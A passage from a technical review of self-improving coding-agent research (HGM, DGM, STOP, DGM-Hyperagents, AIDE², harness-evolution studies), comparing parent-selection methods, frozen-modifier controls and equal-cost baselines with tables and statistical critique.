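*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) gives the stepping-stone idea a stronger test by measuring how well the score of every agent in a search predicts the success of its descendants. The paper uses the result to build a new search method, HGM, which first appeared in October 2025. The name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the term "clade" for an ancestor and all its descendants.

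The correlation is between two numbers for each agent in a finished search: the highest score among its descendants and the number the method uses to choose parents. For DGM and SICA, the second number is the agent's own score. For HGM, it is the success rate of the agent's whole clade. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none. The weighted figures give more influence to predictions based on more task attempts.

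| Benchmark and weighting | SICA | DGM | HGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, weighted | 0.444 | 0.285 | 0.778 |
| SWE-bench, unweighted | 0.444 | 0.406 | 0.512 |
| Polyglot, weighted | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.626 |
| Polyglot, unweighted | 0.274 | 0.357 | 0.873 |

Wang and colleagues call the weak correlation between an agent's score and its descendants' success the Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch. In DGM's SWE-bench search, the weighted correlation is 0.285, so the agents' own scores account for only about 8% of the variation in their descendants' success. HGM's estimate predicts that success much better in three of the four rows, but its lead on SWE-bench is small without the weighting.

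The low correlations for DGM and SICA could arise even if high-scoring agents are the best ones to modify. Every agent in a search descends from the base agent, so the base agent automatically gets the highest possible value for its descendants' success, though its own score is usually among the lowest. The winner's other ancestors get the same value. In any search that makes progress, this lowers the correlation. Agents that the search modifies more often also have more descendants, and so more chances that one of them does well. Noise weakens the correlation further, because an agent's own score comes from fewer attempts than the record of a whole clade.

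Wang and colleagues avoided one circular result when they tested HGM's estimate. They left out the agent's own attempts and the entire branch containing its best descendant, so the prediction had to come from the other branches.

### How HGM searches

The quantity that HGM tries to estimate is an agent's clade-metaproductivity (CMP), the expected quality of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

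$$\mathrm{CMP}(a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'\in C(a)}U(a')\right]$$

$C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ at the end of the search, and $U$ is an agent's success rate. This assumes that the search picks its final agent by true success rate. The future clade doesn't exist yet, so HGM uses the attempts made so far:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tasks solved by the clade}}{\text{tasks attempted by the clade}}$$

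Suppose that agent X solved 12 of 20 tasks and its two children solved 4 and 5 of 20, so its clade has solved 21 of 60, or 35%. Agent Y solved 8 of 20, but its two children solved 11 and 12, so its clade has solved 31 of 60, or 52%. DGM would be 2.7 times as likely to pick X as Y, while HGM would be much more likely to pick Y.

HGM does not simply take the clade with the highest rate. It uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between options with uncertain payoffs. For each agent it draws a random number from the distribution

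$$\mathrm{Beta}\big(\tau(1+s),\ \tau(1+f)\big)$$

where $s$ and $f$ are the clade's solved and failed attempts, and it modifies the agent with the highest draw. The more attempts a clade has made, the closer its draws lie to its success rate. With $\tau=1$, Y beats X in about 97% of draws. A new agent with one success and one failure would beat Y almost half the time, because so little is known about it. The factor $\tau$ is the total budget divided by what remains. It grows as the budget runs out, which makes the search explore less towards the end.

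HGM's other main change is in how it tests agents. DGM tests each new agent on at least ten tasks straight away. HGM assigns one task at a time, choosing the agent by a second round of Thompson sampling based on each agent's own record. An agent that starts badly therefore receives few further tests. HGM creates a new agent only when the number of attempts so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This allows about 16 agents after 100 attempts and about 55 after 800. At the end, HGM compares agents by a cautious lower estimate of their success rate, so that an agent with a perfect record on three tasks doesn't win.

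Wang and colleagues also prove that a search with access to the true CMP could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel Machine. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions: only the final agent's quality counts, tests are repeatable, each modification uses one unit of the budget, and searching for proofs uses none. Under these conditions, CMP is exactly the value that an optimal decision-maker would compare when choosing between a parent and its child. The proof does not cover HGM itself, which uses an estimate of CMP. CMP depends on the best agent a clade will eventually contain, while the estimate averages over the agents it already has. HGM gives more tests to strong agents, a heuristic that shifts this average towards the best ones.

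### HGM against DGM and SICA

Wang and colleagues ran all three methods from the same base agent with the same models and a limit of 800 task attempts. On SWE-bench they used GPT-5 to modify the agents and GPT-5 mini to attempt the tasks. On Polyglot they used two versions of the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder.

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot subset | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
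| Base agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM came first on both benchmarks, but on SWE-bench it solved only two more tasks than DGM, which solved two more than SICA. On Polyglot, the reported percentages are consistent with 18, 16 and 15 tasks solved out of 59. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is eight or nine percentage points, so the experiment can't show which method is better.

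The saving in computing time is much larger. HGM used less than half of DGM's CPU-hours on SWE-bench and about a seventh on Polyglot. All the methods had the same limit on task attempts, so the saving did not come from running fewer tests. Wang and colleagues expected this saving because HGM creates and tests agents in parallel and starts a new job as soon as a processor is free. The choice of parents may have contributed little to the saving.

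SICA builds only on its best agent, so it provides a second comparison with DGM's archive. DGM's lead shrinks to two tasks on SWE-bench and one on Polyglot. SICA came this close on SWE-bench even though it stopped improving after 360 of its 800 attempts because its prompts became too long for the model. It tests every agent on all 60 tasks, so it reached 50% after testing about six agents. The short runs may partly explain why DGM's archive made so little difference. With 800 attempts, DGM can test at most 13 agents on all 60 tasks, whereas its original run produced 80 agents.

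In a longer run, HGM used 8,000 attempts across all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and started from an agent with only a shell. With GPT-5 mini, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, above the best human-designed agent on the leaderboard using the same model. To check for overfitting, Wang and colleagues ran the evolved agent on SWE-bench Lite. Of its 300 tasks, 93 also appear in SWE-bench Verified. On the other 207, the base agent scored 34.8% and the evolved agent scored 40.1%. SWE-agent, the strongest human-designed agent with checked results, scored 39.6%.

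Wang and colleagues interpret this as proof that coding ability improved in general. The gain on new tasks is 11 tasks out of 207, a little over one standard error, and the lead over SWE-agent is one task. With GPT-5, the evolved agent scored 48.8% on the same 207 tasks, against 48.3% for SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, again a difference of one task. The evidence supports the claim that HGM's agent is about as good as a leading human design, but is too weak to establish how much of the gain from the search carried over to new tasks.

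### How much the choice of parent matters

If HGM's way of picking parents were much better than DGM's, the difference should have been clearer. The random-parent experiment in *Hyperagents* also suggests that how parents are picked matters less than having an archive. Random selection reached an average score of 0.428, compared with 0.532 for the usual rule, which uses each agent's score and number of children. Random selection achieved about four-fifths of the improvement, and the difference was not statistically significant with five runs each.

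In a third version, Zhang and colleagues started with random selection and let the agents rewrite the selection rule. In every run, the agents replaced it within a few iterations with a form of Upper Confidence Bound, a known method that adds a bonus to the scores of agents with few children. Later rules added bonuses for recent or unusual agents and increased exploration when progress stalled. The median score was 0.491, between the medians of the other two versions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the evolved rules were too complicated and too sensitive to their settings to beat the hand-written one.

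Better selection may mainly make a search more reliable. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) describes tests of Thompson sampling in research agents that build a tree of solutions to a machine-learning task. Choosing where to branch next is the same problem in these trees as in an archive of agents. Compared with random choice, Thompson sampling with the option to back out of failing branches more than halved the number of failed runs but hardly changed the best scores. In MLEvolve, another such agent, switching to this method beat the original in five of nine competitions and tied with it in a sixth.

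SIFT chooses parents by comparing agents with each other instead of by absolute score. Fu and colleagues use a language model to judge the comparisons, then combine all the wins and losses in a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that can also rank chess players from their games. This produces a ranking of the whole archive, and an agent's rank determines its chance of becoming a parent. SIFT outperforms DGM, but this may be because it uses newer models.

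Liu and colleagues object that earlier systems use their archives only to rank agents when choosing the next parent. MGM also uses the stored logs as evidence for what to change, so old agents remain useful even if they are never modified again. To make agents comparable, it favours test tasks that some earlier agent has failed, so that different branches attempt the same ones. However, Liu and colleagues' simulation can't test the stepping-stone idea, because correcting a feature in their model never makes an agent worse. The search therefore never has to pass through a worse agent to reach a better one, and the only difficulty is uncertainty about which features are wrong.

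### Whether these searches are open-ended

DGM and DGM-Hyperagents search for higher scores while keeping an archive of past attempts. Zhang and colleagues call this use of an archive "open-ended exploration", but it doesn't meet their own definition. *Hyperagents* defines open-endedness as the ability to keep inventing new, interesting and increasingly complex things without a fixed objective or a predefined end. DGM has a fixed objective, its benchmark score, and stopped after 80 iterations. Its selection rule also excludes any agent that solves every task, so a perfect score would end that line of development. DGM-Hyperagents ran for up to 200 iterations on tasks that didn't change.

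An archive gives a search more places to start from, but it can't supply new problems once the agents have learned what they can from the old ones. In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, which would free the search from a single objective "as in true open-ended processes". They also leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues state that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", which they describe as a long-term motivation. Progress in their experiments levelled off within a few hundred iterations, and they think this may be due to the fixed tasks and scoring.

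## Whether a better coding agent is also a better self-improver

The hope that such searches might one day speed themselves up rests on an argument about coding skill, which has four steps:

1. Changing an agent's code is a programming task.
2. A coding benchmark measures how well an agent does programming tasks.
3. So an agent with a higher score also makes better changes to its own code.
4. Those changes produce agents with still higher scores, which make still better changes, and the gains compound.

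In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues use this argument to distinguish their system from STOP, where doing well on the tasks does not necessarily take the same skills as self-improvement.

The argument combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that self-modification helps, meaning that a search finds better agents when the agents it produces also make the later modifications. The second is that the ability to improve transfers, meaning that an agent that has become good at making better agents for some tasks can do the same for new ones. The third is that improvement accelerates, meaning that each gain makes the next one larger or quicker to find. The experiments so far give fairly good evidence for the first claim, some evidence for the second, and none for the third.

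### Weak points in the argument

Improving an agent means finding out what is wrong with it and then changing its code, and only the second step resembles a benchmark task. A SWE-bench task starts from an issue that somebody has already written, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. When an agent fails 48 of 60 tasks, nobody has written such an issue. The self-improving system has to work out from long logs whether a failure came from the scaffold or from a bad guess by the model, and which of many possible changes would also help on other tasks.

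DGM's agents never do this part, because o1 writes their issues from a prompt that no agent can edit. In that prompt, Zhang and colleagues give o1 a lot of advice, such as avoiding `while True` loops, in which an agent can get stuck. For Polyglot, they added detailed rules for writing valid tool definitions. A better coding agent may carry out o1's requests better, but it doesn't improve o1's choice of requests. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to agents diagnosing themselves, and used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them. In their later paper, *Hyperagents*, they call this fixed step a bottleneck.

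A benchmark score also depends on more than the quality of the code an agent writes. For example, DGM's best agent makes extra attempts at each task, which can raise its score without making any single edit better. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's score only weakly predicts its descendants' success, which is consistent with this, although noise in the scores explains part of their result.

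Even if a higher score did mean better self-modification, the gains might not compound, because each improvement leaves fewer flaws to fix. If each cycle makes an agent 10% better at improving itself but uses up 20% of the improvements still available, each cycle gains 12% less than the one before (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88). Gains grow from one cycle to the next only if the agent's skill rises faster than the supply of improvements shrinks.

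### STOP with stronger and weaker models

In STOP, the earliest of the direct tests, a short program for improving other programs rewrites its own code, and each new version carries out the next rewrite. Zelikman and colleagues scored the improver on a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program sees ten-bit strings, each labelled by whether some hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the right labels for new strings. The prompts for rewriting the improver did not include the parity task, so the model could not tailor the improver to it directly.

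Average accuracy on 50 new instances of the puzzle rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, but fell with GPT-3.5 and the open-weight model Mixtral. Only three of 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained 3% or more. GPT-3.5 was the worse self-improver even though it started at 65%, against 61% for GPT-4. GPT-4 started lower mainly because it more often wrote ambitious programs that ran out of time. This result comes from one small puzzle with a short time limit, but it is evidence against the idea that a task score measures the ability to self-improve.

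One of GPT-3.5's failures shows how an improver can do better on other programs than on its own code. Some of the model's improvers made random replacements in a few lines of whatever program they were improving. This did little harm to a short parity program but damaged the improver's own, longer code. STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so the next round started from the damaged version.

Zelikman and colleagues also took one of the better GPT-4 improvers, from the fourth round, and applied it unchanged to five other problems.

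| Problem | Original improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| String puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying a logical formula (3SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network in two (maxcut) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved version did better on all five, though barely on the assignment problem, so its search method was evidently useful for improving programs in general. The experiment doesn't show whether the improved version was also better at improving improvers. It had no control in which the original improver carried out every round, so GPT-4's gains could have come simply from more rounds of search.

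### Runs with the modifying agent frozen

Zhang and colleagues ran this control for both DGM and DGM-Hyperagents. They kept the archive and the tasks but had the initial agent, rather than the agents it produced, make every modification. The brackets give 95% intervals over five runs.

| System and task | Initial agent | Best agent, modifier frozen | Best agent, full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, SWE-bench | 20.0% | 39.0% | 50.0% |
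| DGM, Polyglot subset | 14.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% |
| DGM-Hyperagents, paper review | 0.0 | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) |
| DGM-Hyperagents, reward design | 0.060 | 0.213 (0.180 to 0.348) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |

In DGM, the frozen modifier produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 gained on Polyglot. More than half of the improvement was therefore possible without self-modification, using a fixed agent that kept editing and an archive to hold the results.

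The remaining 11-point gap on SWE-bench is a little over two standard errors if both agents attempted all 200 tasks, and the remaining ten-point gap on Polyglot is about one standard error. Zhang and colleagues report a single score per benchmark for the frozen version, but all three of DGM's ordinary Polyglot runs finished at least ten points above its score. The frozen version improved quickly at first and then slowed. One likely reason is that the base agent could still only overwrite whole files, while the code it had to edit kept growing.

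The share of new agents that could still edit code is more direct evidence, because it measures the modifications themselves. It was 51.3% in the full SWE-bench run and 32.5% with the modifier frozen, which fits 41 and 26 working agents out of 80. It was also 32.5% in the run without an archive, where agents modified themselves but were hardly better at coding than the base agent. They made no more working children than the base agent did, as the argument from coding skill predicts.

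This evidence is limited because a child that works isn't necessarily better than its parent. The comparison also measures only how well an agent carries out a request written by another model, since DGM's instruction-writing step stayed in place in both versions. Carrying out requests is the part of self-improvement most like a benchmark task, so coding skill should help most there.

In DGM-Hyperagents, the meta agent also decides what to change, so freezing it tests more of the process. The difference between the full and frozen systems was larger there, and every run of the full system beat every run with a frozen meta agent in both domains. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains come partly from a better meta agent and not just from repeated editing of the task agent.

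That seems right, but the frozen meta agent was a very weak baseline. Its one-sentence instruction didn't include reading earlier results. Many evolved meta agents benefited from code that put those results in the prompt, which a person would normally do from the start. The frozen meta agent could also waste edits on its own code, since those edits never took effect in this version.

The two domains are not independent tests either. An agent that got none of its first ten paper reviews right was not evaluated further in either domain and received zeros for the remaining tasks. The initial agent's reviews were in the wrong format, so a run got little feedback on its reward functions until it fixed the format, which most of the frozen runs never did. A fairer control would freeze a meta agent whose instructions already tell it to study the results.

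### Measuring the ability to improve

A full system that beats a frozen one might have learned how to improve agents in general, or only how to improve them on its own tasks. To find out, Zhang and colleagues introduced a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent $M$ starts from a task agent $A$ and produces up to $k$ new task agents from $A$ and its descendants, without changing itself. A validation set picks the best of them, $A^*$, and the measure is its gain on held-out test tasks:

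$$\text{imp@}k = \text{score}(A^*) - \text{score}(A)$$

Because separate tasks choose the agent and score it, a lucky validation score does not inflate the result.

They applied the measure with $k=50$ to grading Olympiad mathematics solutions, using agents from five earlier runs on paper review and reward design. From each run they chose the agent whose descendants had improved on it most, not the one with the highest score. For an agent $i$ with score $\alpha_i$ and a set of descendants $D(i)$, they calculated

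$$G(i)=\frac{1}{|D(i)|}\sum_{j\in D(i)}(\alpha_j-\alpha_i)\,0.6^{\,d(i,j)}$$

where $d(i,j)$ is the number of modifications between $i$ and its descendant $j$. A gain made by a child counts for 60% of its size and a gain made by a grandchild for 36%. Only agents with at least three descendants were eligible. Choosing agents this way makes sense if a high score is a poor guide to the ability to improve.

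They then tested which part of the chosen hyperagents mattered, by resetting the task agent, the meta agent or both to their initial code.

| Part taken from earlier runs | Median imp@50 | Five runs, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 |
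| Both | 0.630 | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 |

The meta agent accounts for nearly all of the benefit. The worst of the five runs with a transferred meta agent and an initial task agent beat the best of the five control runs, in which neither agent was transferred. If transferring the meta agent made no difference, the probability of this result would be 1 in 252.

Agents from the hand-adapted DGM runs had a median imp@50 of 0.0, and none gained more than one point. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that DGM's earlier gains depended on the instructions people had written for each domain. However, the comparison changes more than the agents, because the DGM agents had to follow a fixed instruction-writing step, while the hyperagents could choose what to modify.

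All the hyperagent runs used the same model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to write the modifications. The initial meta agent achieved almost nothing even with this strong coding model, so coding skill alone was not enough. The successful meta agents had never evolved on a coding benchmark. Their results are evidence that an ability to improve agents can transfer, but they don't show that a coding score measures this ability.

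### What the meta agents learned

The evolved meta agents contain tools like those a careful researcher would set up. One reads recent evaluation files and adds the success rate and error messages to the prompt. Another records every agent's score and compares the average of the last five scores with the average of the previous five. A memory file stores conclusions as well as numbers, such as that one reviewer was accurate but too harsh and that a later one had overcorrected. Some meta agents also changed their instructions based on how many iterations were left, calling for fundamental changes early and only safe fixes at the end.

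One check looks for a task agent that gives nearly every input the same answer. A paper-reviewing agent, for example, accepted 99% of papers and was 49% accurate. After the check flagged this, later changes raised its accuracy to 63%. None of these tools is specific to paper review, which makes the transfer to mathematics grading plausible. But Zhang and colleagues credit the tools based on reading the code, and did not remove them one at a time to measure what each contributed.

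### The effect of starting from zero

The initial grader scored zero because of its output format, so any meta agent would get a large imp@50 just by fixing the format. Giving every solution the same valid grade would probably score around 0.3, because the two most common grades make up about 35% each, according to the evolved grader's notes. A sensible prompt would score higher still. The hand-built ProofAutoGrader reaches 0.670 with one model call per solution.

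The individual runs also seem to differ more in whether they had a grader that reliably gave valid answers than in degree of skill. Of the 20 runs in the table, nine ended at 0.19 or below and eleven at 0.54 or above, with none in between. Once a run had such a grader, it seems to have reached roughly what the model could do with a reasonable prompt.

The method for choosing the transfer agents may have strengthened this effect. The growth formula favours an agent just before a format repair, because its own score is low and its descendants' scores are much higher. The chosen meta agents may therefore have been particularly good at noticing that a scorer rejects every answer. This skill is useful and fairly general, and the initial meta agent clearly lacked it, but it is much narrower than "improving the ability to improve" suggests.

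A stronger test would start from a grader that already gives valid answers. In the run closest to this, a transferred meta agent that was free to modify itself improved ProofAutoGrader by three points. No matching run used the initial meta agent, so the result is weak evidence of how much the transferred one contributed.

### Whether improvement accelerates

Zhang and colleagues tested whether gains compound, in which case a search that starts with a better improver should pull further ahead over time. They ran DGM-Hyperagents on mathematics grading for 200 iterations, with the meta agents free to modify themselves. Runs that started from transferred hyperagents ended at a median of 0.640 (interval 0.550 to 0.720), against 0.610 for runs that started from the initial hyperagent. The difference was not statistically significant.

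The transferred hyperagents improved faster early on, but the others had nearly caught up by the end, as one would expect from a head start rather than from compounding. The frozen experiment also suggests a head start, because transferred hyperagents that could not change their meta agent had already reached 0.630 after 50 iterations. Allowing self-modification and running four times as many iterations raised the median by only one point.

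Zhang and colleagues reply that gains become harder as scores rise, so a small lead near the top may mean more than it seems. This is reasonable, but 0.640 was probably not the limit, since the run that started from ProofAutoGrader reached 0.700 on the same test. Zhang and colleagues also measure progress in iterations, and an evolved meta agent may make more model calls in each one, so a run that improves faster in its early iterations may not improve faster for the same amount of computation.

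AIDE² most directly tests whether a self-improved agent can speed up its own improvement. Srikanth and colleagues argue that an evolved agent should take over the outer loop, which rewrites the research agents, only if it runs it better than the agent that produced it. They call this comparison the ignition test. The evolved agent from step 47 of their main run ran the outer loop in one arm, and Weco's production agent ran it in the other. Both arms began by rewriting the same step-47 agent, and each had three runs of 50 steps.

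The evolved agent's runs ended at an average grade of 0.780 and the production agent's at 0.782, a gap well within the variation between runs. The evolved agent's average reached its final level after about 20 steps, and the production agent's after about 40. With only three runs per agent, a few lucky early rewrites could produce this difference in speed, though it would matter a great deal if it were real. Srikanth and colleagues call the results inconclusive and claim only that the evolved agent was not obviously worse at running the loop.

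The step-47 agent clearly outperformed the production agent on the contest problems of ALE-Bench, but this did not lead to better final grades in the outer loop. If skill at coding tasks makes an agent better at self-improvement, the effect should have been most likely to appear here, because AIDE²'s selection tasks consist of improving programs, including scaffolds for language models. That is much closer to the outer loop's work than fixing bugs is.

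A ceiling on scores may have hidden a difference, though. Both averages are close to the 0.778 that the main run reached, which could be near the highest score a scaffold can get from Gemini 3 Flash on these tasks. If so, the number of steps needed to reach that score is a more useful measure, but it requires many more runs. A research agent's results vary from run to run, and the outer loop can accept a rewrite that scored well by luck and build on it. Srikanth and colleagues would also want to test every final agent on held-out benchmarks, and they consider the whole experiment too expensive.

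A cheaper addition would be a third arm, with the simple agent from the start of the main run running the outer loop. The production agent was already highly developed, so the evolved agent could have become better at improving agents and still failed to beat it. Comparing the evolved agent with the simple one it started from would measure that change directly, and the difference might be large enough to detect in a few runs.

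## Comparisons at equal cost and counts of lost abilities

A self-modification run makes hundreds or thousands of task attempts. The same computation could give the unmodified agent several tries at each task. Self-modification is worth the computation only if the rewritten agent beats that alternative and the tasks it newly solves outweigh any it can no longer do.

### Evolving the scaffold or trying again

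Wang, Zhu and colleagues (July 2026) compared these uses of computation in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a version of the benchmark that repairs 28 of its 89 tasks. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, starting from a scaffold that offers only a shell, and allowed each method up to five attempts per task.

- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and submits one of them.
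- Sequential refinement gives each attempt a summary of the one before.
- Scaffold evolution attempts every task once, rewrites the shared scaffold using the logs, and repeats. The procedure comes from *Agentic Harness Engineering*, minus a component that imports scaffolds already tuned to the benchmark.
- Per-task evolution, which the paper calls harness scaling, rewrites the scaffold separately for each task.

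The table shows scores averaged over the three models, with two runs each. "One attempt" is the usual success rate, and "any of five" counts a task as solved if at least one of the five attempts passes.

| Method | Without test results | With test results, one attempt | With test results, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
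| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Scaffold evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| Per-task evolution | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

When the model had no test results and had to evaluate its own work, sampling still raised the score by about four points, while evolution ended slightly below the starting scaffold. With GPT-5.4, evolution lowered the score from 75.3% to 69.7%.

Sampling beats evolution by 82.0% to 69.7% when it can use test results to pick the winning attempt, but this gap is weak evidence about the scaffolds because the same tests decide the score. A developer with a new bug report has no such tests. The 82.0% is the share of tasks that the starting scaffold solves at least once in five tries. By the same measure, evolution reaches 79.0%, and nearly all of the remaining gap comes from GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 64.6% with evolution and 74.1% with sampling. With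 GPT-5.4, evolution was two points ahead. The fairer reading is that rewriting the scaffold between attempts gave no benefit beyond that of making five attempts.

The budgets are equal only for these 89 tasks. Evolution uses 445 attempts once, and after that the agent needs one attempt per task, while sampling always needs five. On 1,000 further tasks, sampling would use 5,000 attempts and the evolved agent 1,000. This saving matters only if the evolved scaffold is better on tasks that were not used to evolve it. The counts leave out the resources used to write the new scaffolds, an amount Wang, Zhu and colleagues consider small.

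The researchers used test results from 45 tasks to evolve a scaffold, chose the best version on 10 more, and tested it on the other 34. The average score was 63.2% before and after evolution. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed level and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. The result of a single attempt changes a model's score by about 1.5 points, so evolution had no visible effect. However, a test of this size could miss a true gain of several points.

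Five rounds is also a short search. When Claude Opus 4.6 had double the budget, its score on the held-out tasks fell by 0.3 points. But *Evo-Bench* (2026) reports that scaffolds evolved by Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 kept improving as the search grew from 10 rounds to 20. That is a reason to try longer searches, though it doesn't show that they would beat repeated attempts.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues found most of the edits sensible. The shared scaffolds gained reminders about the remaining turns and checks that the required files exist. The per-task scaffolds collected notes on single tasks, such as which version of the Coq proof assistant to install before building a particular compiler. These notes save time but rarely turn a failure into a success, because the remaining unsolved tasks are mostly beyond the model's abilities. The model already solves two-thirds of this benchmark with a plain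 shell, so a better scaffold has much less to fix than it did with DGM's base agent.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, measured how much of a gain extra computation can explain. They took 21 cases in which evolution had significantly raised the score on the selection tasks, and gave the starting scaffold as much computation as the evolved one used. This reproduced 14% of the gain on average, and benchmark-specific shortcuts accounted for another 54%. More of the gain remained unexplained on SWE-bench Verified, over half in all five cases. Ding and colleagues rightly treat this remainder only as an upper limit on what might generalise. In three of the five cases, neither computation nor shortcuts explained any of the gain, yet in two of those three the evolved agent did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

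Simple sampling also does well in searches for programs other than agents. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared methods on nine mathematical problems, spending $20 per method on each problem. A baseline that shows the model a random selection of its earlier working programs, without favouring the best, matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine.

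### Games that reward new tools

Wang, Zhu and colleagues found a setting where changing the scaffold beats trying again with a fixed one. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar visual game by playing it, and its score depends on how few moves it needs compared with a person. They started from VISTA, a scaffold designed for these games, and allowed 2,000 moves per game. With Claude Opus 4.8, letting the agent write its own memory, tools and skills raised the average score over 25 games from 43.3 to 77.5. The score rose in 19 games and fell in four. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the average rose from 21.1 to 38.2.

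One game required matching small symbols that could be rotated or mirrored. GPT-5.6 Terra misread the symbols. It cleared one of six levels in 1,415 moves when it could write only notes. When it could write tools, it wrote a program that compares the pixels of two symbols in all eight orientations, and cleared all six levels in 256 moves.

The "matched budget" in this experiment counts only moves, not reasoning or tool runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 ran its own tools about 130 times per game. EdgeBench, where the agent writes a program that plays a game such as NetHack, is a stricter comparison because both methods get 12 hours, including any time spent editing the scaffold. The self-modifying agent's advantage is smaller there, with scores of 54.7 against 48.3 using Claude Opus 4.8 and 49.8 against 45.9 using GPT-5.4. It won seven of the ten pairings of game and model.

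In both benchmarks the agent adapted its scaffold to one game at a time, and nobody tested the adapted scaffold on another game. The gains resemble those of Live-SWE-agent, which makes tools during a task and then discards them. They support the claim that adapting a scaffold to a hard, unfamiliar task helps when there is plenty of feedback, but not that a scaffold evolved on some tasks will help with others.

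### Sixteen evolved agents, task by task

An average score can hide losses, since an agent that gains ten tasks and loses eight scores about the same as one that gains two and loses none. Wang, Wang and colleagues counted both gains and losses in *Beneath the Surface* (November 2026). They applied four evolution methods to two scaffolds on two benchmarks, using GPT-5.4 throughout, which produced sixteen evolved agents, each from a single run.

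The four methods were AHE, from *Agentic Harness Engineering*; HyperAgents, whose meta agent is editable; A-Evolve, which accepts an edit only if the score rises; and GEPA, which keeps agents that are best on at least one task. The methods could change the source code of one scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. With the other, OpenAI's Codex, they could change only the prompts, settings and code around the program. The benchmarks were Terminal-Bench 2 and τ³-Banking, a set of 97 customer-service tasks for a bank.

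Every agent attempted every task eight times. Reliability is the average success rate over those attempts, and a task counts as covered if at least one attempt succeeds. 27 banking tasks and 20 terminal tasks were held out, meaning their results were never used to evolve the agents. *Beneath the Surface* reports how much these tasks contributed to the overall change, and the table's held-out column is calculated from that contribution.

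| Benchmark and scaffold | Method | Change in reliability, all tasks | Change in reliability, held-out tasks | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Change in cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, mini-SWE-agent | AHE | +5.4 | +4.2 | 15 | 4 | +14% |
| | HyperAgents | +5.2 | −0.5 | 13 | 10 | +5% |
| | A-Evolve | −1.2 | +0.5 | 7 | 6 | −11% |
| | GEPA | +0.8 | −0.5 | 10 | 6 | +26% |
| Banking, Codex | AHE | +5.9 | +5.6 | 12 | 6 | +13% |
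| | HyperAgents | +6.6 | +1.9 | 11 | 2 | +12% |
| | A-Evolve | −2.2 | −1.9 | 9 | 8 | −3% |
| | GEPA | −0.8 | −0.5 | 6 | 9 | 0% |
| Terminal, mini-SWE-agent | AHE | +4.4 | +8.1 | 4 | 3 | −17% |
| | HyperAgents | +1.8 | +3.1 | 3 | 4 | −14% |
| | A-Evolve | +2.1 | +4.4 | 2 | 2 | +1% |
| | GEPA | +2.7 | +6.3 | 4 | 2 | −9% |
| Terminal, Codex | AHE | +2.1 | +2.5 | 5 | 4 | +9% |
| | HyperAgents | +2.7 | +3.1 | 2 | 5 | +25% |
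| | A-Evolve | −2.0 | −4.4 | 1 | 3 | +16% |
| | GEPA | −1.8 | −6.9 | 2 | 5 | +14% |

Reliability rose in eleven of the sixteen agents, and eight of those eleven cost more per attempt. All sixteen gained some tasks and lost others. With mini-SWE-agent on the banking tasks, HyperAgents gained 5.2 points of reliability while losing ten tasks that the starting agent had covered.

Much of this turnover could occur without any change to the agent. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. Two sets of eight attempts by the same agent would therefore disagree almost half the time, and the task would be counted as gained or lost. Comparing two sets of attempts by the starting agent would show how many losses to expect by chance, and therefore how many of the reported losses are real.

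The scaffold clearly caused some of the losses. The Codex agent evolved with GEPA fell from six successes to one on a task to write a program that reproduces an image. It submitted a wrapper that depended on another file in its workspace, which worked there but failed in the isolated test environment. The same agent rose from no successes to seven on a database repair task because it copied a fragile log file before inspecting it. The starting agent had destroyed the log by opening the database.

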